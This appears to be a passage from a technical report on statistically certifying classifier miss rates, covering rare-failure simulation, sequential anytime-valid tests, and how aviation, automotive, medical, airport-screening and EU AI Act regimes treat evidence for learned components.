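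It takes 2.5 million obstacles to show directly that the six channels jointly miss no more than 1.2 in a million, the same number as for a single channel with that miss rate. Redundancy may well make the train much safer. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, find clear evidence that diverse versions bring some increase in reliability over one version. But the size of the increase has to be either measured in joint tests or assumed.

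If two different detectors each find all 60 held-out cracks, the data support a bound no lower than 4.9% on the rate at which both miss a crack, the same bound as for each detector alone. Multiplying the two bounds would give $4.9\%\times4.9\%=0.24\%$, but the data don't support that figure because the same 60 cracks are the only evidence about joint misses.

The design also increases false alarms, since any of the six channels can stop the train. If each channel processes one image per second and independently raises one false alarm per million images, the train will stop needlessly about every 46 hours.

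### Finding rare failures in a simulator

A simulator can produce millions of obstacles, but plain random simulation wastes most of them on easy cases. Importance sampling draws difficult cases more often and corrects for this with importance weights, the same method used for a changed mix of alloys. Each case's weight is its natural probability divided by the probability with which the analyst draws it. The estimated miss rate is the total weight of the misses divided by the number of runs.

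Suppose one simulated obstacle in 10,000 is very faint, and the detector misses 10% of the faint ones and none of the others. Its miss rate is one in 100,000. Estimating that rate with a standard error of about 10% of its value takes roughly 10 million plain runs. If the analyst makes half of the obstacles faint and weights each miss among them by 0.0002, the same precision takes about 1,900 runs.

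The saving depends on knowing where the failures are. Suppose the detector also misses one ordinary obstacle in 100,000, which doubles its miss rate. The 1,900 runs contain about 950 ordinary obstacles, so there is a 99% chance that none of these misses appears. The estimate will then be about half the true rate, and the calculated margin of error will not reveal the problem.

Multilevel splitting can find a path to rare failures when the analyst doesn't know which cases are difficult. The analyst runs, say, 1,000 random cases and keeps the 10% with the lowest detection scores. The analyst then makes small random changes to these cases to produce 1,000 new ones that score at least as low, and again keeps the lowest 10%. If six such rounds reach the threshold for a miss, the estimated miss rate is $0.1^6$, or one in a million, after about 6,000 runs. Dong and colleagues use this method to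 estimate error rates within small neighbourhoods of images. It works best when scores fall gradually towards the threshold, and it can overlook a group of failures that no gradual path reaches.

Both methods estimate the miss rate in the simulator. They can support a real miss rate of one in a million only if the gap between simulation and reality is smaller than one in a million, and a test of a few thousand real obstacles cannot show that it is.

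### Shadow mode and near misses

Operation can supply more real cases than any test programme could. In shadow mode, a frozen classifier runs on live inputs while a person or an older system makes the decisions. A thousand trains with drivers, each running ten hours a day, would accumulate 30 million hours in about eight years.

Less strict limits are easier to support. If the factory makes 10,000 parts a day and one in 1,000 is cracked, it will produce about 300 cracked parts in a month and 3,000 in ten months. If the detector finds them all, the first sample supports a limit of 1% on its miss rate, and the second supports 0.1%. Inspectors would have to examine every part without seeing the detector's output, and cracks that both they and the detector miss would still go uncounted.

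The evidence applies only to the version of the classifier that produced it. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) studied updates to language models that were meant to change answers on only one subject. A medical update to one model changed 9.9% of its decisions on other subjects, but a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed this, because accuracy on those subjects rose by 1.1 percentage points.

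They therefore run the old and new versions side by side and certify how often their decisions differ outside the intended subject. This requires no labels. The comparison would be a weak safeguard for the crack detector, because if one part in 1,000 is cracked, two versions that differ on only 0.1% of parts could differ on every cracked part.

Near misses are more common than accidents, but counting them does not necessarily give a tighter bound on the accident rate. If every accident starts as a near miss, the accident rate equals the rate of near misses multiplied by the probability that a near miss becomes an accident. Suppose trains run for a million hours with no collisions and 50 near misses, in which the detector recognises an obstacle only just in time. The 95% upper bounds are 63 near misses per million hours and a 5.8% chance that a near miss ends in a collision. Their product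 is 3.7 collisions per million hours, which is higher than the upper bound of 3.0 calculated directly from a million hours without a collision.

Near misses lower the bound on the error rate only if other evidence, such as measured braking distances, limits how often they become failures. They also don't reveal the failures of a detector that detects most obstacles early but misses a few entirely, because those failures occur without near misses. They mainly help engineers choose which situations to test next.

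### Checking the bound repeatedly

An ordinary bound is invalid if the operator recomputes it every week as operational data arrive and stops as soon as it falls below the limit. Each check gives an unsafe detector another chance to pass by luck, and the operator keeps the certificate even if later data would push the bound back above the limit.

In a simulation, Usama and Qadir set the true rate of changed decisions equal to the 2% limit, so an ordinary 95% test should pass at most 5% of the time. When they recomputed the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound after every five cases, it fell below the limit at some point in 33% of runs.

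Anytime-valid tests keep the error below 5% however often somebody looks. One of them works like a bet against the claim that the miss rate is at or above the limit $\varepsilon$. The tester starts with a capital of 1 and picks a lower rate $q$ as a guess. After each crack found, the capital is multiplied by $(1-q)/(1-\varepsilon)$, and after each miss by $q/\varepsilon$. If the true miss rate equals the limit, the expected capital after each case is unchanged:

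$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{1-q}{1-\varepsilon}+\varepsilon\,\frac{q}{\varepsilon}=1.$$

At higher miss rates, the capital shrinks. By Ville's inequality, it then has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so the tester may stop and certify whenever it does.

For the crack detector, with a limit of 5% and a guess of 1%, each crack found raises the capital by 4.2%, and each miss cuts it to a fifth:

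| Misses | Cracked parts needed, size fixed in advance | Cracked parts needed, checked after every part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 73 |
| 1 | 93 | 113 |

After 60 cracks without a miss, the capital is only 11.9, so the manufacturer would need 13 more. In return, it may continue testing after a miss, which the fixed test does not allow.

Usama and Qadir spread the starting capital over several guesses. At a limit of 2%, their test passes after 172 cases without a change, compared with 149 for a fixed-size test. In the simulation, it falsely certified 3.3% of runs. A more general version, with bounds valid for every limit at once, takes 451 cases and falsely certified 0.05% of runs.

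These tests correct only for repeated checking. The tester must choose the limit and the guess before the first case, and the cases must still be independent draws from the conditions that the certificate covers. If the factory switches halfway through to an alloy whose cracks are harder to detect, the capital accumulated on the first alloy can bring the total past 20 even though the detector is missing too many cracks in the second.

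## What do regulators and standards ask for?

The maker of a classifier usually derives a limit on its miss rate from the risks of the intended use and then has to show that the classifier meets it. Aviation authorities, medical regulators and vehicle standards do not set one limit for every classifier, and they differ on whether the evidence must include a numerical bound, which data it must come from, who checks it, and what happens when the maker changes the model.

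| Regime | Numerical bound | Data | Who checks | After a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European aviation guidance | Yes, against a limit the applicant derives | Independent data that reflect the conditions of use | The aviation authority | Impact analysis, then new evidence where needed |
| Road standards ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | The maker sets its own target | Known scenarios and a search for unknown ones | The maker, an assessor or an approval authority | Renewed analysis |
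| UL 4600 for autonomous products | No fixed value | Whatever the safety argument relies on | An independent assessor | Updated safety argument |
| US medical devices | Sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals | Independent clinical cases, also by subgroup | The FDA | New submission, unless the change is minor or authorised in advance |
| European airport screening | Yes, but the required rates are secret | The test centre's own items | Government test centres | The result covers only the tested version |
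| EU AI Act | Declared accuracy, no general minimum | Relevant and sufficiently representative data | The maker or an outside body | New assessment after a substantial modification |

### What European aviation guidance requires

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published the most detailed requirements for learned components. Its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (March 2024) covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Applicants can use it to prepare for approval until formal rules exist. An earlier version was already binding on individual projects through *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), a special condition for small aircraft that requires applicants to demonstrate compliance with every applicable objective in the guidance.

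One of these objectives, LM-04, calls for quantifiable generalisation bounds, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer. These bounds are numerical guarantees about performance on inputs the model has not seen. Applicants typically combine extensive tests with theoretical analysis. Other objectives require them to choose suitable performance measures and check the model on independent data that reflect the conditions of use. The crack detector's 4.9% bound from 60 held-out cracks would be a guarantee of this kind if the alloys in the test matched those in use. The objective does not specify how low the bound has to be, which depends on what happens to the aircraft when the detector misses a crack.

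Aircraft engineers assign each function a development assurance level, from A if its failure could be catastrophic to E if its failure would have no effect on safety. A failure at level C noticeably reduces safety margins or adds to the crew's workload. EASA will at first accept learned components only at level C or below, and only if the developer trained them offline on labelled examples. The developer cannot claim a lower level just because the learned component is a small part of a larger system.

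Changing the computer on which the model runs can also invalidate the evidence. The applicant has to analyse the effect of any such change and decide which objectives to assess again. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, explains that developers usually train a network on one platform and convert it to run on another, and the performance guarantees must still hold after the conversion. If the converted crack detector rounds its scores differently, a few faint cracks may score below the threshold. The safest course is to freeze the converted version and run the final test on that.

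Cima and colleagues also say that developers may evaluate several models on the test set, but must control this reuse carefully to avoid invalidating the guarantees. Their report doesn't give a numerical adjustment for it, such as the Bonferroni correction.

### Who decides whether the data are representative?

Every certificate depends on the test data matching the conditions of use, and EASA commissioned a two-year research project, MLEAP, partly to find out how an applicant could show this. In *MLEAP*, Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues identified more than 15 factors that influence whether a dataset is complete and representative, reviewed over 80 references, and tried the most promising methods on tables and images. All the methods helped to structure an assessment, but none could isolate even a subset of the factors, and an expert still had to interpret the results.

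The regime has a serious gap, because an applicant can compute a bound to two decimal places while the claim that the data represent real use rests on judgement. According to EASA's slides on the project, developers often don't address whether the data are representative, and few tools exist for checking it. The project also found that some theoretical measures of generalisation based on the size of a network's weights correlate negatively with how well the network generalises, so an applicant who relied on one could choose the worse model.

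One of the project's test cases, a system that looks for dents and lightning damage on aircraft in service, closely resembles the crack detector. Its target is to detect all or most of the damage, with "95% accuracy". This could mean that the system finds 95% of damaged spots, or that 95% of all its answers are right. If damage is rare, a system that never reports damage could achieve the second. A requirement for a safety-critical detector therefore has to specify the miss rate.

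A crack detector used in aircraft maintenance would probably count as a tool rather than as part of the aircraft. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that such a tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on an output without verifying it, the tool should be qualified in proportion to the risk. Verification of a detector has to include the parts it passes, because an inspector who re-examines only the parts it flags will catch its false alarms but not the cracks it missed.

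### Rules and standards still in draft

EASA published its first proposal for formal European rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, but the rules are not yet in force. EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU AI Act. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which sets the terms for the rulemaking, starts from the 2024 guidance. The requirements do not depend on any particular technology, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and AVweb reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will then apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

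In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of its guidance that adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge. The draft also covers advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. The comment period ended on 12 August.

The industry standard is also late. A joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, is writing it as one document with two numbers, ED-324 and ARP6983. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reported about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and a publication target of June 2026. In late October 2026, the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December.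 Documents with supporting information and worked cases should follow by the end of June 2027.

The first issue will cover only models that do not learn in use, were trained on labelled examples, and perform functions at level C or below. A frozen crack detector meets the first two conditions. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

The FAA started from individual applications instead of general guidance. Its first example was a Collins Aerospace neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, which is a level D function. Collins submitted a description of the network, its operational design domain, its training data and its test results, and the FAA and Collins agreed in writing on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules. Labeled test data is easier to get for this network than for crack detection. The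 network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, which can supply the right answer for as many test inputs as Collins wants, while each additional crack image requires another cracked part.

### A traffic detector under joint review

Daedalean's visual traffic detection system is a harder test of the approach. It uses neural networks to detect other aircraft, birds and parachutes in images from onboard cameras, including those that broadcast no position. The aeroplane version is called PilotEye, and the helicopter version is called Ailumina Vista. EASA and the FAA are reviewing the system at the same time, and each is following the other's progress. AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (2025) gives the intended assurance level as C.

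Daedalean freezes its network before installation. Its chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, told Scerri (2025) in *Inside Daedalean’s push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* that the company collects images on flights over different regions of Europe and the United States, trains on one dataset, verifies on a separate one, and then locks the algorithm. More data can lead to a new version, but the aircraft does not learn in flight. AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye* adds that the company tests and validates each update before a technician installs it on the ground. The system tolerates some dirt and fog, but its performance falls as visibility worsens, so the weather in the test flights matters as much as their number.

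Neither account gives a miss rate, a confidence bound or the number of encounters with other aircraft in the test set. A statistician would ask for the number of encounters first, because the bound depends on how many independent encounters there were, not on the number of video frames.

The expected approval date has moved repeatedly. Daedalean's early roadmap put the application in December 2021 and certification in 2023, followed a year later by an upgrade to level B and direct control of the aircraft. By summer 2025, the system had passed two of four audits, the third was about to begin, and approval was expected by the end of the year. EASA's AI programme manager later mentioned a possible date in early 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois names systems that warn pilots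 of a runway overrun as another product that might be approved first.

EASA's conference paper of September 2026 lists the agency's proposal, guidance and research on AI but no approved product. This suggests that the traffic detector had still not been approved, although the list covers rules and studies and might omit an approval. Destinus, a maker of unmanned aircraft, announced in August 2025 that it would acquire Daedalean, the detector's developer.

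### Road vehicles and trains

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a vehicle works as designed but the design is inadequate, such as a camera system that fails to recognise a pedestrian in glare. It divides scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The maker has to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable.

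The maker decides what is acceptable by setting an acceptance criterion, then derives a validation target from it. If the criterion is one hazardous failure in 100,000 hours, for example, the rule of three gives a target of about 300,000 representative hours without a failure. The standard does not prescribe the criterion, so a maker who picks a lenient one gets an easy target. For fully automated vehicles, a 2022 EU regulation gives an indicative value of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation but allows manufacturers to use other measures.

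ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds requirements for AI components in vehicles. Developers must turn vehicle safety goals into requirements for the model and its data, check the datasets for gaps, and build an argument that the model's errors do not create unreasonable risk. The document sets no general limit on the miss rate. A manufacturer could use a binomial bound in this argument, but a bound for the test data would not show how the model behaves in scenarios for which nobody has collected data.

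UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires the developer to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the product is safe enough. An assessor independent of the developers examines it. The standard lists hazards and questions that the case must address and requires the developer to monitor safety indicators in operation. It does not set an acceptable rate of perception errors. Its long lists help developers catch conditions they might have forgotten, such as a new alloy, but a developer can address every item and still have only 60 examples of cracks in its dataset.

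Under railway standards, engineers set a tolerable rate for each hazard, such as $10^{-7}$ per hour for the driverless freight train. The software also gets an integrity level, which determines the development techniques the supplier must use. Those techniques suit hand-written code, so researchers have looked to UL 4600 for trains that use neural networks to recognise obstacles.

### Medical devices

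The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closest to asking for a statistical certificate of a classifier's error rates. Its guidance on software that detects disease in images recommends reporting sensitivity (one minus the miss rate) and specificity (one minus the false-positive rate), both with confidence intervals. It also recommends that makers test on cases independent of those used for development and report results for relevant subgroups, for instance by sex, age, clinical site and imaging equipment.

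In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and decides without a doctor whether to refer the patient to a specialist. In the main study, 198 of the patients with usable results had the disease at a stage that called for referral. The software detected 173 of them, a sensitivity of 87.4%. The lower end of the exact two-sided 95% interval is 81.9%, so the miss rate could be as high as 18.1%.

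A bound of 18% would be far too high for the crack detector, but the FDA weighed it against the fact that many people with diabetes do not get regular eye examinations. The software also tells patients with a negative result to come back for another test in a year, whereas there may be no later chance to find a missed crack. The study also shows that more positives cannot make up for a higher miss rate. With no misses in 60 cracks, the two-sided interval for the crack detector's sensitivity has a lower end of 94%, well above the lower end for the study's 198 patients.

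Results for subgroups are much less certain. If a classifier detects all 20 diseased patients in a subgroup, its observed sensitivity is 100%, but the lower confidence limit is 83%. Reporting results by subgroup can therefore reveal a large failure but can rarely rule one out.

The FDA also has the clearest procedure for changing a frozen model. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission. Since 2022, US law has allowed the maker to submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker may release versions that follow it without a new submission.

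Approving the retraining in advance under such a plan does not bound the new version's miss rate. The bound has to come from test data, and testing every version on the same 60 cracks would loosen it, as it does for competing candidates. A careful plan would therefore reserve fresh positives for every release.

### Airport screening

The test for airport scanners is closer to the statistical ideal. The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an organisation of European states, runs a Common Evaluation Process for security equipment, in which test centres measure performance against agreed detection standards. The equipment includes software that finds prohibited items, such as knives and guns, in X-ray images of bags. The maker submits a fixed version, and the test centre supplies the items.

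Under this arrangement, the people who train the algorithm do not choose the test cases. The required detection rates and details of the tests are secret, mainly so that attackers cannot exploit them, but secrecy also prevents makers from tuning their software to the test set. However, outsiders cannot check how many items the centres used or whether the pass mark allows for chance.

Passing the test also doesn't show what share of weapons the software will miss at an airport. That share depends on which weapons people bring and how they pack them, and someone hiding a knife won't place it randomly in the bag. A result for a fixed set of threats can show that the software meets a standard for those threats. To estimate the miss rate in use from that result, the airport would need to assume how often each kind of threat occurs.

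### The EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, AI systems classified as high-risk must be trained, validated and tested on data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The systems must also have an appropriate level of accuracy, and makers must declare in the instructions what that level is and which metrics they used. The Act itself sets no minimum accuracy and requires no confidence interval. If a maker declares only overall accuracy, the miss rate remains unknown.

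The requirements apply differently across sectors. Under the text adopted in 2024, they apply directly to high-risk medical devices. For aircraft, motor vehicles, trains and airport security equipment, lawmakers must take them into account when writing each sector's rules, as EASA's proposal is meant to do for aviation. A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment. If a system continues to learn, however, changes that the maker specified in advance and the first assessment covered do not count as substantial.

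Under the 2024 text, these requirements were to apply from 2 August 2026 to a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. The European Parliament and the Council had to agree to the postponement.

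### Can a good process replace a bound?

Aviation regulators have long accepted evidence of how ordinary software was developed. Failures that could destroy a large aircraft must be extremely improbable, around one per billion flight hours, and nobody can test software for that long. Developers follow a standard called DO-178C, which requires more checks at higher assurance levels. The standard explicitly assigns no failure rate to software that passes them.

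EASA's guidance extends this idea to learned components under the name "learning assurance". Bezzecchi and colleagues quote its definition, which calls for planned and systematic actions to show, "at an adequate level of confidence", that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. Confidence here is an auditor's judgement. Unlike the 95% in a binomial bound, it has no percentage and does not refer to repeated samples.

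Regulators have good reasons to require process evidence. A binomial bound can be false because an engineer looked at the test images, because two photographs show the same part, or because an inspector relabelled only the misses. Records of how the team collected, split and labelled the data can reveal these problems, which the final count cannot. Process checks can also find faults that a small test would probably miss, such as a conversion error that affects one camera setting in a thousand.

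Process evidence does not measure anything about the finished classifier, which is the case against using it alone. Two teams can follow the same steps and end up with miss rates of 1% and 10%. A reviewer of ordinary software can trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, but cannot trace a requirement to particular weights among the millions in a network. Some familiar software checks also lose their value. For example, test coverage is the share of a program that the tests exercise, but a single test can reach 100% on a network because every input passes through all the neurons to some degree.

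The FAA has raised a similar objection to ED-324. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it is concerned that the draft emphasises development processes over evaluation of the deployed model. SAE International and EUROCAE describe the draft as performance-based, with thresholds and accepted errors, so the disagreement is about emphasis. This disagreement matters most at level C and below, where limits on the miss rate may be high enough to test. If the manufacturer needs a miss rate below 5%, a test on 59 cracks can provide direct evidence, and there is little excuse for relying on process evidence instead. If it needs a miss rate of one in ten million, no feasible test can demonstrate it, and process evidence can make the claim more believable but can't establish the rate.

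The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of the deployed model, including its expected error, a statistical level of confidence, and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. Data must also cover the whole range of valid inputs. If this last requirement is taken literally, the manufacturer could not include alloy C in the detector's operational design domain until it had data on that alloy, however low the bound for the other two alloys.
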